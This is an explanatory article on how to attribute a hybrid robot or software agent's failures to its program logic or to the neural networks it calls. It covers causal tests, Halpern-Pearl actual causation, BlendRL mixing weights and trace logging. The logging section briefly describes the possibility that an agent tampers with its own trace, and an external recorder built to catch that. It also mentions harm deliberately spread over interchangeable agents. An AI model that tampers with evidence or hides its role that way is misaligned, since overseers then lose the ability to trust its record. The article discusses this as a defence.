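# Attributing the Behavior and Failures of Hybrid Agents to Program Logic or to the Neural Networks It Calls

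## Programs that call neural networks

A hybrid agent is a computer program that acts through a robot or a computer screen and calls one or more neural networks while it runs. The program logic is the agent's ordinary code, including its conditions, loops, thresholds, arithmetic and the order of steps. Anyone who knows the programming language can read it. The neural networks get their behavior from training, which stores it in millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they read code. A network that the program calls as a function is a callee. The program gives the callee an input, waits, and continues with whatever output it returns.

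A hybrid agent may behave unexpectedly because of its code, a network's output, or a mismatch between the two. Suppose a robot drives past a cup it should have picked up. The failure would look the same from the outside whether the detector missed the cup, the code discarded the detection because the minimum size was set too high, or the detector returned the size in pixels to code that expected centimetres. In the last case, each component works correctly on its own.

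### What passes between program and network

Most callees are detectors, learned controllers or model queries.

The program sends a detector a camera image, usually with a word or phrase describing what to find, and gets back a list of boxes, outlines or single points marking where it appears. The list can be empty. Ordinary code then does the geometry. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave their household robot a function called `point_at()`, which sends a phrase to a pointing network and returns pixels. A separate function, which calls no network, then uses the depth camera to turn a pixel into a position in metres.

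A learned controller turns a short instruction from the program into motion. It runs the motors, using new camera images as it goes, until it stops. Many current controllers are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that map images and a sentence directly to motion. The controller returns very little to the program, often just a status such as "finished". *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot agent, HexaAnything, that never counts this status as success, because a controller can finish moving while the object is still outside the container.

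In a model query, a program asks a question of a language model, or of a vision-language model that takes images as well as text, and uses the answer as a value. The answer may be free text or just 0 or 1. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built agents that use model queries to operate desktop software. Their function `stateSatisfies()` checks a condition written in English against the current screen and returns 0 or 1. One of their programs passes it "menu shows Reload" and clicks Reload only if the function returns 1.

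### Code as Policies and a current system

The best-known early example is *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a system from Google's robotics group. Codex, a code-writing language model from OpenAI, was given a command in English and some worked examples. It wrote a Python program, which the robot ran. For "if you see an orange, move backwards", the program is two lines long, an `if` on `detect_object("orange")` and a velocity command. The detection functions used MDETR and ViLD, networks that find objects described in free text. *Code as Policies* names CLIPort, a learned controller, as a possible implementation of the function `put_first_on_second()`, but on the real tabletop robot a scripted routine did the picking and placing. A reader therefore cannot tell from a call to that function whether a network moves the arm.

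By 2026 learned controllers were good enough to attempt whole tasks, and the program acted more as a supervisor. In *RoboDuo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a short program at the start of each episode. The program lets one VLA try the entire task, then calls `is_task_complete()`, which queries a model about the latest camera image. If the task is complete, the program stops. Otherwise it works through a list of small steps, such as grasping the black bowl. It hands each step to a second VLA trained on short skills, checks the result after every attempt, and allows at most three attempts per step. The two VLAs produce every motion. On the long tasks of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the program raised one VLA's success rate from 87.4 to 91.6 percent and another's from 93.6 to 96.2 percent without changing their weights. On a real robot arranging fruit, success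 rose from 11 to 16 of 30 trials, an encouraging result from a small sample.

### A program that clears a table

Real systems carry a lot of machinery, so a toy program is easier to think with. This one clears empty cups from a table:

```python
1  cups = detect("cup")                      # callee: detector
2  if len(cups) == 0:                        # program logic
3      stop()                                # program logic
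4  cup = min(cups, key=distance)             # program logic
5  answer = ask("Is this cup empty?", cup)   # callee: model query
6  if answer == "yes":                       # program logic
7      grasp(cup)                            # callee: learned controller
8      place(cup, "tray")                    # callee: learned controller
```

Line 1 calls the detector to find cups. If it returns none, the program ends. Line 4 picks the cup nearest to the gripper, using an ordinary distance function. Line 5 sends the question and a picture of that cup to a vision-language model. If the answer is "yes", one learned controller grasps the cup and another puts it on the tray.

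Four lines are program logic and four call networks, but the two are less separate than the comments suggest. The wording of the question and the choice to ask it before grasping are also part of the program. Line 6 only compares two strings, but one of them comes from a network. Lines 2 and 6 are both model-dependent branches, meaning that their conditions depend on what a callee returned. The comparison in line 6 is also brittle. If the model returned "Yes." with a capital letter and a full stop, the robot would leave an empty cup standing, even though the model had answered correctly and the comparison had worked as a programmer would expect.

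In one failed run, two cups stood on the table, and `detect()` located both correctly. Line 4 picked the nearer one, which was full of coffee. `ask()` returned "yes", so the program went on to line 7, and the gripper closed and lifted the cup. `place()` tilted the cup on the way to the tray, and the coffee spilled over the table. The program did not crash or show an error message.

The most obvious cause of the failure is the vision-language model's wrong answer. However, the program also relied on that single answer without checking again, and the second controller carried the full cup at an angle suitable only for an empty one. There are therefore grounds for blaming the program or the controller as well.

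The mistake is plausible. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial*, the model behind the robot's question function was GPT-5, which correctly answered 64.7 percent of the benchmark's single-image spatial questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best model in the comparison, GPT-6 Astra, reached 82.1 percent. Those questions concern direction, distance and size, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well a model would answer a question about coffee. Gao and colleagues also caution that such answers lean towards what a scene of that type usually contains, and that a wrong answer in words looks just like a right one.

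*VLA-Touch* (2025) describes a robot with a touch sensor that was told to find out whether a cup was full or empty and to put it on a plate if it was not empty. In one exchange, a model received raw images from the sensor and answered that the cup was likely empty. In another, it received a force reading of about 0.66, with a note that an empty cup gives around 0.55 and a full one around 1.1, and it placed the cup on the plate. The model took opposite actions in the two exchanges, which had the same task but different forms of input.

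### Who wrote the program, and what determined the action

A language model often writes the program, but it is a mistake to credit or blame that model for everything the robot does. Suppose a language model wrote the table-clearing program on Monday and the robot ran it on Tuesday. The model took no part in Tuesday's run. It had no picture of the coffee and answered no question about it. Similarly, in VisProg, an early system for questions about images (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022, *Visual Programming*), the language model writes the whole program without seeing the image. Knowing who wrote the code therefore doesn't establish what determined an action during the run, which can include networks that the language model had no part in.

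The cleanest separation of program logic from the networks it calls comes from Chen and colleagues. They had five language models each write a control program for each of 14 tasks, practise on ten training episodes, and revise the program. The researchers then froze each final program and ran it on the test episodes, 469 in all, without further involvement from the model that wrote it. Every program could call the same functions, backed by the same pointing network and GPT-5. Programs by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 completed 51.4 percent of the episodes, those by GPT-6 Astra 47.3 percent, and those by Gemini 3 33.3 percent. Programs by two small open Qwen models each completed about 5 percent.

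The text of the program matters a great deal, but Fable 5.1 did not choose the object in any particular episode. The choice came from applying rules that Fable 5.1 had written earlier to the pixels from the pointing network and the answers from GPT-5 during the run. A good author may also get better output from the same network by asking it a better question, and in that case even the gap between 51 and 5 percent is not due to logic alone.

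Systems differ in how far they separate writing a program from running it. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a strong language model writes and repairs robot skills in simulation, and the researchers then freeze them. Three of the frozen skills succeeded in 148 of 150 trials on new layouts with no model running, so the language model's only contribution to those trials was the code it had already written. *HexaShell* (2026) is near the other end. Its model writes a short block of Python, reads the output, and then writes the next block, so it can respond to what happens throughout the task. *Code as Policies* also mixed writing and running to a small degree. Its programs could call `parse_obj()`, which used another program written by a language model to turn a phrase like "the left most block" into an object name.

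RoboDuo shows how easily the effect of the model that writes a program can be confused with the effect of a model the program calls. In its main setup, a single fine-tuned Qwen model with two billion parameters writes the program before the run and serves as its completion check during the run. Wang and colleagues then replaced this model with GPT-6 Astra and kept both VLAs and the retry limit unchanged. Mean success on eight altered versions of the benchmark rose from 39.3 to 41.5 percent with one set of VLAs, and from 45.7 to 49.8 percent with a better-trained set. They attribute the differences to the generated programs. This does not follow, because GPT-6 Astra also took over the completion check, and better yes-or-no answers inside the same program could produce the gain too. Some of the gain may also be noise, since GPT-6 Astra was tested on 50 episodes per condition. Separating the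 effect of the program from that of the check would require a run in which one model writes the program and the other checks completion.

### What to repair, what to test, what the code explains

Developers need to know which part of the agent to fix. The spilled coffee might call for a better vision-language model, a second question from another camera angle, or a rule that the arm carries every cup level. Guessing is risky because the component people usually suspect may not be at fault. *RoboARC* (2026) reports on seven coding agents solving physical puzzles with a robot arm, and its researchers labelled transcripts from a sample of 1,210 runs. In the standard setting, a wrong estimate of an object's position or size accounted for only 5 percent of failed attempts, so a better detector would have fixed very little. Commands that could not have reached the goal accounted for 25 percent,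 and commands that should have worked but that the robot or the object did not follow accounted for 38 percent.

*Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) classifies each failure by the smallest change that would have prevented it. A split or merged object counts as a perception error, while a fixed size filter or match threshold in the program counts as poor code design, even though both may look like a robot that cannot see. Some benchmarks go further and give the program perfect object positions. One tier of *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this to distinguish mistakes in the algorithm from mistakes in vision.

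An auditor needs to know which parts of a hybrid agent to test. In *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, Google's announcement of Code as Policies, Liang and Zeng (2022) warned that generated programs may cause unintended behavior on physical hardware unless somebody checks them before each run. Checking the table-clearing program guarantees that the robot never grasps a cup unless `ask()` has returned "yes", but it doesn't show how often `ask()` returns "yes" for a full cup. The auditor has to test that with pictures of cups, including difficult cases such as black coffee in a black mug. RoboDuo's gains likewise depend on the accuracy of the completion check, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If the check wrongly returns a yes, the program ends the episode, and even well-written recovery code never runs.

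Liang and colleagues call their generated programs "interpretable as they are represented in code", which is fair up to a point. The table-clearing code fully explains why the robot picked the nearer of the two cups that the detector had reported, but it does not explain why the neural network returned "yes".

In a task from Gao and colleagues, a readable rule explains part of a robot's behavior, but not all of it. The robot has to put a kebab and a piece of bread into an oven and then close the door. A VLA working alone succeeded in 17 percent of 100 trials, and sometimes closed the door with one item still outside. When HexaAnything called the same VLA, success rose to 48 percent, because the door could now close only if both items were inside. "The difference lies in where decisions are made", they write. The rule explains why the door stays open when an item is still outside. But a language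 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran throughout, tracking the remaining steps, verifying progress and revising the next call to the VLA, so some of the VLA's earlier decisions had moved into readable code and others into another network.

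## What it means to say that the program or the network decided

It is tempting to ask whether the program or the vision-language model decided to lift the full cup. The answer depends on what "decided" means, and a little notation helps to pin that down. The action a of a hybrid agent is a function of its direct inputs and of whatever its networks returned:

a = P(x, c₁, …, cₙ)

P is the program. The direct inputs x are whatever reaches the code without passing through a network, such as the user's command or the position of the gripper. Each cᵢ is the output of one callee. In the table-clearing program, c₁ is the list of cups from `detect()`, c₂ is the answer from `ask()`, and c₃ and c₄ are the motions that `grasp()` and `place()` produce. One can test what any of these contributed by changing it, keeping the rest fixed, and seeing whether the action changes.

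### Two contrasts

The callee contrast measures how much the action depends on one network. One replaces that network's output cᵢ with another output cᵢ′, keeps P as it is, and counts how often

P(x, c₁, …, cᵢ′, …, cₙ) ≠ P(x, c₁, …, cᵢ, …, cₙ)

For the program contrast, one keeps the outputs, replaces P with another program P′, and counts how often

P′(x, c₁, …, cₙ) ≠ P(x, c₁, …, cₙ)

Neither number is defined until someone chooses the replacement. Suppose the robot encounters 100 cups, one at a time. `ask()` is right about 90 of them, always returns a plain "yes" or "no", and returns "yes" 50 times. Only whether the robot grasps the cup counts as the action here.

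| What changes | Replacement | Cups for which the action changes |
|---|---|---|
| Output of `ask()` | The correct answer | 10 |
| Output of `ask()` | A coin toss | About 50 |
| Output of `ask()` | The opposite answer | 100 |
| Line 6 of the program | Accept "Yes." as well as "yes" | 0 |
| Line 6 of the program | Grasp every cup | 50 |
| Line 6 of the program | Grasp if the answer is "no" | 100 |

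The agent and the cups stay the same throughout, but the network's influence ranges from 10 to 100 percent and the program's from 0 to 100, depending on the contrast used. "The network decided" is therefore incomplete in the same way as "Leeds is further away", because both need a comparison. The two percentages need not add up to 100, so they cannot be read as shares of one decision. For example, reversing the network's answer changes every action, and so does reversing the program's test in line 6.

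Published methods use different replacements. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to investigate harm that groups of AI agents cause, and its basic test removes a suspect's contribution altogether. In the cup example, removing the answer would make the robot leave all 50 cups it grasped, including the empty ones. This measures how much the robot relied on `ask()`, not how often `ask()` was wrong.

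*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether correcting a step would fix a failed run. A language model proposes three small edits to the step, which scores 1 if any of them turns the failure into a success and 0 otherwise. The paper reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, though for all but 201 of those repairs a model predicted the new outcome without an actual run. A score of 0 shows only that those three edits did not work, and a different edit might have.

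The program contrast holds the network's outputs fixed, which does not always work. If line 4 picked the farther cup instead of the nearer one, the recorded answer would still be about the nearer one, so keeping it would make little sense. If the program asked a second question, there would be no recorded answer to it. The experimenter can call the network again, but then the outputs are no longer fixed. The same choice comes up when the experimenter replaces a detector's output, because `ask()` would then normally receive a different picture. They can keep the later outputs at their recorded values or recompute them, and the verdict sometimes depends on which.

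### Three roles of a callee

The program can use a network's output in three ways. It can weigh the output against other values, let it determine which branch to take, or use it as the whole action, with only a thin wrapper of code around it.

`detect()` plays two of these roles. In line 2, it determines which branch the program takes, because the program checks whether its list is empty. In line 4, it supplies the positions that the program weighs when comparing the cups' distances. If the cups are 30 and 50 centimetres away, an error of five centimetres doesn't change the choice, but an error of 25 could reverse it. A callee in this second role can be wrong quite often without affecting what the robot does.

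`ask()` uses the network's output only to select one of two branches. The programmer wrote both in advance, one for "yes" and one for any other output.

`grasp()` and `place()` call a controller that produces the robot's whole action. The code supplies only the object, the destination and the timing of the call, so almost any change in the controller's output changes the robot's motion.

These roles depend on how one describes the action. `grasp()` had no effect on which cup the robot picked up, because line 4 had already selected it, but `place()` almost entirely determined how far the cup tilted. People who disagree about whether "the network decided" are often talking about different actions.

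### Where the but-for test fails

Lawyers' standard test for causation is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. In the coffee run, the wrong answer, the lack of a second check and the tilt of the cup all pass this test. Having several causes is not a problem, since most events do, but it is a problem when nothing passes the test.

Consider a robot with two detectors in a fallback chain:

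```python
objects = detect_a("cup")
if len(objects) == 0:
    objects = detect_b("cup")
```

The table holds a vase and no cups, and both detectors are prone to mistake this vase for a cup. `detect_a()` returns the vase, so the program skips `detect_b()`, and the robot grasps the vase. If `detect_a()` had correctly returned an empty list, the program would have called `detect_b()`, which would have returned the vase, and the robot would have grasped it anyway. So `detect_a()`'s error fails the but-for test, and `detect_b()` never ran. According to the test, neither detector caused the robot to grasp a vase that it took for a cup, which can't be right.

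Philosophers call it preemption when two routes could each have produced an outcome, but one produces it first and keeps the other from operating. In the usual example, which *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses as a test case, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it first, but Billy's would otherwise have shattered it a moment later.

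Halpern and Judea Pearl had proposed a definition of "actual cause" to deal with such cases, and Halpern's 2015 version is the simplest. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X really had the value x, and the outcome really happened.
2. There is some other value x′, and some set W of other variables, such that setting X to x′ while freezing W at the values it actually had prevents the outcome.
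3. X is minimal, so that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The but-for test is the special case in which W is empty. In the fallback chain, W contains the output of `detect_b()` in the actual run, which was nothing because the program never called it. If we hold that fixed and set the output of `detect_a()` to an empty list, the robot has no object to grasp, so `detect_a()`'s error is an actual cause. `detect_b()`'s tendency to make the same error is not an actual cause, because `detect_a()` returned the vase regardless of what `detect_b()` would have done.

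This pattern is easy to find in ordinary software. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a loan system that turns down an applicant who is a woman with bad credit. If we change her gender and recompute everything, the system still denies the loan, this time because the credit check fails. If we instead hold the check at its recorded value of "not failed", changing her gender changes the outcome, which identifies gender as the actual cause. An auditor who only reran the system with the gender changed would have concluded that gender was not the cause.

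The analysis of the vase assumes that `detect_a()` could return either the vase or nothing. If it could also have returned a box around an empty patch of table, the robot would have reached there given that output, and the error would pass the plain but-for test. Actual causation therefore depends on the available alternatives, as the two contrasts do.

The kind of error the detectors share also matters. Suppose a real cup is on the table and both detectors miss it. Either could have prevented the failure by finding the cup, so each miss is a but-for cause and the causes are clear. A fallback chain catches misses by the first detector, but it does not prevent false alarms and makes their cause harder to find.

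### Both detectors, or a detector and a threshold

Now suppose that the program always runs both detectors and grasps if at least one reports a cup. Both mistake the vase for a cup. This is a case of overdetermination, because either report is enough to trigger the grasp. Correcting one detector changes nothing, and this time freezing the other at its actual value does not help, since that value keeps the robot grasping. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the two errors together are the cause, and each alone is only "part of a cause". Under the two older Halpern-Pearl definitions, each error is a cause in its own right, because they allow one to set the other detector to a value it never had. *Causes and Explanations*, which introduced the approach, does this for two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest.

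The difference between a cause and part of a cause depends on which variables the investigator includes, so it would be a mistake to rely on it heavily. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that has two sufficient causes, lightning and a dropped match. If the investigator adds a variable for "match but no lightning" and makes the fire depend on that variable or on lightning, lightning becomes the only cause, and the match is no longer even part of one.

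Programmers often add variables of this kind without meaning to. A program can count the reports and grasp if there is at least one, or it can grasp if `detect_a()` reports a cup and check `detect_b()` in an `elif`. The robot behaves identically either way, but an investigator who models every branch will blame both detectors in the counting version and only `detect_a()` in the `elif` version.

The other hard case is an action that needs two errors at once. Suppose the detector reports the vase as a cup with a confidence score of 0.4, and the program accepts anything above 0.3, although the detector's documentation recommends 0.5. The robot would have left the vase alone if the detector had not reported a cup, or if the threshold had been 0.5. A threshold of 0.35 would have made no difference, so the choice of alternative matters here too. Both errors are but-for causes, and both count as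 causes under all three Halpern-Pearl definitions. The definitions don't provide a way to split the blame between the two. Shapley values are one attempt at that, and they average a component's contribution over all the orders in which one could fix the components.

Sardianos and colleagues have a simple statistic that distinguishes the two situations. Take the effect of removing all the suspected components together, subtract the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, and divide by the joint effect. For the two redundant detectors, this gives (1 − 0 − 0) / 1 = 1. For the detector and the threshold, using corrections instead of removals, it gives (1 − 1 − 1) / 1 = −1. A value near 1 means that testing components one at a time will find none of them responsible. Sardianos and colleagues worry that somebody might arrange this on purpose by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable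 agents. To find the cause in such cases, they propose replaying the run with recorded events pinned, which is the same technique as Halpern's freezing.

Halpern writes that there is no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, only that it is useful. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate a principle that any good theory should satisfy. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, gave the first procedure that provably finds every actual cause of an event, and showed it to be practical for models of up to 15 variables. The table-clearing program would fit within that limit, but an agent that loops for an hour would not unless somebody first decided which variables to leave out.

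### BlendRL and the meaning of a mixing weight

Some agents seem to offer a shortcut, because they contain a number that looks like the network's share of the decision. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, trained agents for Atari games that combine a neural network with readable rules. In *Kangaroo*, the player climbs ladders to reach a captive joey while monkeys throw coconuts. The network reads the last few screen images. The rules work on a list of objects and their positions, and one of them tells the player to go right if it is to the left of a ladder on the same floor. Each side assigns a probability to every action, and the agent draws its action from the mixture:

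π = β · π_neural + (1 − β) · π_logic

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. In the main version it comes from another set of readable rules, which raise it when a monkey or a coconut is close and lower it when nothing is around. GPT-4o wrote the rules, and training determined their weights.

It is natural to read β = 0.7 as "the network made 70 percent of the decision". A line of algebra shows why this is wrong. Subtracting π_logic from both sides gives

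π − π_logic = β · (π_neural − π_logic)

The left side is the difference the neural policy makes compared with using only the rules. It equals β times the disagreement between the two policies. If both assign the same probabilities, the network makes no difference, even at β = 0.99.

The network can also have a large influence when β is small. Suppose β is 0.3 and the network assigns a probability of 1 to going up, while the rules assign 0.40 to right, 0.35 to left and 0.25 to up. The mixture then assigns 0.475 to up, 0.28 to right and 0.245 to left. Up is now the most likely action, though the rules alone would have favoured right. The network supplied 0.3 of the 0.475, or about 63 percent.

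The weight β itself depends on the list of objects, as does everything the rules do. In the published experiments, Shindo and colleagues made that list without a network, using the extraction module from *OCAtari* (2023), which reads objects from the game's memory or finds them by colour. But BlendRL can also take its objects from a learned detector, and outside Atari it would probably have to. If that detector missed a monkey, β would fall and the rules would take over. Anyone reading β would then attribute the agent's behavior to logic, even though a network's error had determined it.

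In a similar experiment, Shindo and colleagues hid each object from the trained agent with a probability of between 10 and 50 percent. Scores dropped significantly, and they suggest this is because the agent may hand control to the rules while enemies are nearby.

The successor system, *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same mixture but replaces hand-written relations such as `left_of` with small neural networks. In the game *Skiing*, the blending rules always give control to the logic side. That side consists of readable rules whose conditions come from networks, so networks would still have a part in steering even if β were zero.

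For BlendRL, Shindo and colleagues recorded about 1,000 steps of *Kangaroo* and of *Seaquest*, a game in which a submarine rescues divers and shoots sharks. They plotted β and the highest probability that each of the two policies gave to any action. The agent made substantial use of both policies within an episode. During training on *Seaquest*, the balance moved from the rules towards the network. Their explanation is that a beginner meets few enemies and mostly collects divers, while a better player survives into stages with many enemies to shoot.

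They also compared the rule-based β with one that a neural network computes. The rule-based version had higher average returns (186 against 91.6 on *Kangaroo* and 39.9 against 17.8 on *Seaquest*) and used the two policies more evenly. In a further case study, they looked at which parts of the input each policy responded to. The network's attention maps were mostly noise when the rules had control, but highlighted relevant objects when the network did. In that case, the rules sometimes missed a monkey right beside the player. They conclude that the rules let the network specialise in quick reactions.

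This is decent evidence that the agent uses both policies and that each handles a different part of the task, but weaker evidence about which policy determined any given action. The highest probability shows how confident a policy was but not which action it favored, so the plots don't show how often both policies favored the same action. The value of β also depends partly on the training method, which included a term that rewards values near the middle to keep either policy from going unused. A direct test would set β to zero at a single step, leave the rest of the state unchanged, and compare the action probabilities before and after.

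### Cause and fault

A component can cause a failure without being at fault. It is at fault when it breaches its contract, meaning the behavior that its name, documentation or tests specify. In the coffee run, `place()` was a cause of the spill, but if its contract is only to put an object on the tray, it was not at fault.

A component can also breach its specification without causing the failure. *A Causality Analysis Framework for Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Wang, Ayoub and colleagues, 2013) studies the software of a pump that gives patients a dose of painkiller when they press a button. In one recorded failure, a task filed the patient's request in the wrong queue, as a message that the drug reservoir was empty. The alarm task read that message and then failed to sound the alarm in time. Both tasks breached their specifications, but only the misfiled request caused the patient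 to get no dose. The method first checks each component's recorded behavior against its own specification, then tests whether the failure would still have happened if the faulty component had behaved correctly. *A General Trace-Based Framework of Logical Causality* uses the same test to separate the breaches that contributed to an accident from those that hardly mattered.

For a hybrid agent, one must check both whether the network it calls met its contract and whether the program would have done the right thing if the network had.

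| | Program right, given the contract | Program wrong, given the contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract kept** | Neither is at fault. `ask()` correctly returns "yes", and a guest pours coffee into the cup before the gripper closes. | The program is at fault. The detector returns sizes in pixels, as its documentation states, and the code treats them as centimetres. |
| **Contract broken** | The network is at fault. `ask()` returns "yes" for a full cup. | Both are at fault. The detector reports a vase as a cup, and the code accepts scores that the documentation warns against. |

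Wang, Ayoub and colleagues assume that the system works whenever every component meets its specification. If it failed anyway, the design would be flawed, and they leave that case aside. That case is harder to leave aside for hybrid agents, where a called component's only specification may be a name like `grasp`. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) allows for such failures by letting a cause consist of actions from programs that are not faulty.

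Causal tests alone cannot fill in the table. When the detector returns pixels to code written for centimetres, converting the detector's output to centimetres lets the robot pick up the cup, but so does leaving the output alone and adding a conversion to the program. The tests therefore don't show which component is at fault. The program is at fault if the documentation specifies that the detector returns pixels, and the detector is at fault if it specifies centimetres. Yet rewriting the documentation would not change P, x, any output or any replay, so no experiment on the running agent could detect the difference.

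Philosophers ran into a similar problem in defining causation. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. This case has the same formal structure as ordinary preemption, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, which strikes most people as odd. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that the equations are not enough and added assumptions about what normally happens. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) uses such assumptions to give the antidote case and ordinary preemption different verdicts. If judgments about causes need a standard of what is normal, judgments about fault probably do too, and in a hybrid agent that standard is the contract.

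Contracts for neural networks are awkward because no network is always right. If the contract for `ask()` is that it returns "yes" only for empty cups, then one "yes" for a cup of coffee is a breach, and the network is at fault. If the contract is that `ask()` is right 95 percent of the time, one wrong answer does not breach it. The program is then at fault for relying on a single answer, with a known 5 percent chance of being wrong, to decide whether to pick up a cup.

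## Logging the run and labelling failures from the log

Checking the coffee run against any contract for `ask()` requires knowing which picture the model received and what the model returned. That information belongs in the trace, the ordered record of a single run. Most of it is lost when the run ends unless the agent saves it during the run.

### What to record at each call

For each call to a network, a useful trace holds:

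- the exact input, including the image as cropped and resized and the full wording of any question
- the version of the network and its settings
- the raw output, with scores for the candidates that the program went on to discard
- the threshold or other rule that the program applied to those scores
- the branch that the program then took
- every later line that used the value

Without these, some failures are impossible to tell apart. Suppose the robot drives past a cup, and the trace holds only the final list of detections, which doesn't include the cup. If the threshold was 0.5, a raw score of 0.02 would mean the detector missed the cup, while a score of 0.48 would mean the program discarded a detection just below the threshold. The exact input matters too. If the program cropped the picture so tightly that the coffee fell outside it, the model may have given a reasonable answer about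 the picture it received.

VisProg, the image-question system, had an early version of such a log. Gupta and Kembhavi gave each of its 20 modules a method that writes the module's inputs and output as a piece of a web page. The interpreter joins the pieces into a "visual rationale", where a reader can look at every box, crop and answer in order.

The program keeps only the model's top answer at each step, so it loses how close the scores were. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. When a VisProg program asked what a large door was made of, the model gave "glass" a score of 0.318 and "wood" a score of 0.317, and the program stored "glass", which was wrong. In another run, the model wrongly answered that a laptop was not made of plastic, by 0.69 to 0.30. The stored answers don't show that the scores were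 nearly tied for the door but far apart for the laptop.

The trace of the coffee run might look like this (the scores and distances are made up):

| Line | Input | Result | Used later in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, `detect` | Camera image, "cup" | Near cup 0.93, far cup 0.88, sugar bowl 0.21. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the two cups | 2, 4 |
| 2, branch | Two cups | False, so the program continues | |
| 4, `min` | Distances of 31 and 52 cm | Near cup | 5, 7, 8 |
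| 5, `ask` | Question, picture of the near cup | "yes" 0.52, "no" 0.47 | 6 |
| 6, branch | "yes" | True, so the program continues to line 7 | |
| 7, `grasp` | Near cup | "finished" | |
| 8, `place` | Near cup, "tray" | "finished" | |

In the last row, `place()` returned "finished" while coffee was spilling over the table. A learned controller's real output is the series of commands it sends to the motors, so a trace without those commands and the arm's positions does not show that the cup tilted.

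Because an agent might tamper with the evidence, Sardianos and colleagues put the recorder outside the agent and number its entries, so that a deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbering. They also store the agent's explanations of its own reasoning, but don't treat them as evidence of what caused its actions. The same caution makes sense for a callee's explanations. If `ask()` had returned "yes, I can see the bottom of the cup", that sentence would belong in the trace, but it would not show that the bottom of the cup affected the answer.

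### Following values backwards and forwards

Dynamic slicing picks out the part of a run that a given action depended on. It works backwards through the trace:

1. Choose the event to explain, such as the call to `place()` on line 8.
2. For each variable that the event read, find the line that last set it.
3. Find the branches that allowed the event to happen.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every line found, until only outside inputs are left.

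`place()` ran because the condition in line 6 was true and line 2 had not stopped the program. It read `cup`, which line 4 had set using `cups` from line 1. Line 6 read `answer` from line 5, which had used `cup`. The slice for `place()` therefore contains lines 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. If the question is only why the robot picked the nearer cup, the slice starts at line 4 and contains lines 1, 2 and 4, but not `ask()`.

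The slice for `place()` leaves out line 7, although the robot could hardly have placed a cup it had not grasped. The slice misses this connection because `grasp()` passes no variable to `place()`, and the two are linked through the cup in the gripper. One can fix this by treating the physical scene as a variable that every controller changes and every camera reads. But in a program that loops, each new picture then depends on every earlier motion, and the slice soon contains almost the whole run.

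Sardianos and colleagues describe the same problem for agents built on language models, where any word in a shared context could have influenced any later action. They group the text by source and discard unlikely links, using overlap in wording and, where the network's internals are accessible, attention scores. They use this to decide what to test, and accept only the results of removing the text and rerunning the agent as usable evidence.

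Slicing also needs an event to start from. If the model had returned "Yes." with a full stop and the robot had left an empty cup standing, there would be no call to `grasp()` to explain. The investigator would have to notice that line 6 had skipped the call and start the slice there.

Taint tracking works forwards. The method comes from computer security, where programmers use it to follow untrusted input through a program. For a hybrid agent, the tracker attaches a label to each callee's output. Whenever the program computes a new value, the value gets the labels of everything that went into it. At each branch, the tracker checks the labels on the condition, and any label there marks a model-dependent branch. For the table-clearing program, this gives:

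| Line | Value | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `cups` | Detector |
| 2 | Condition | Detector: a model-dependent branch |
| 4 | `cup` | Detector |
| 5 | `answer` | Detector, model query |
| 6 | Condition | Detector, model query: a model-dependent branch |

The code makes it clear that lines 2 and 6 depend on networks. The detector's label on line 6 is less obvious. The program cropped the picture for `ask()` around the detector's box, so a badly placed box could produce a wrong answer even from an excellent vision-language model. Line 4 has no `if`, but `min` compares distances internally, so a tracker that looks inside library functions would report another model-dependent branch there.

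A label records where a value came from, but not which values decided whether a step ran. The only argument to `grasp()` is a cup, so it carries only the detector's label, even though the answer from `ask()` determined whether `grasp()` ran. Some trackers handle this by adding the labels of a branch's condition to everything inside the branch. This is accurate but not very useful, because nearly every action in a typical hybrid agent then carries nearly every label.

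A label means that a path exists from the network to the branch, but the network's output may not have made a difference. Line 2 carries the detector's label, but the program would have taken the same branch if the detector had reported one cup or five. Checking whether an output made a difference requires changing it and replaying the run.

The same structure can carry probabilities. Wan and colleagues draw an arrow from each variable in a VisProg program to the variables computed from it. Instead of keeping only the best box and the best answer, they add up the possibilities:

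p(answer) = Σₖ p(box k) · p(answer | box k)

Suppose the detector gives two candidate boxes for the door, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The model answers "wood" with a probability of 0.4 for the first box and 0.9 for the second; otherwise it answers "glass". A program that keeps only the more likely box returns "glass". Weighting the answers for both boxes by the boxes' probabilities gives "wood" a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55.

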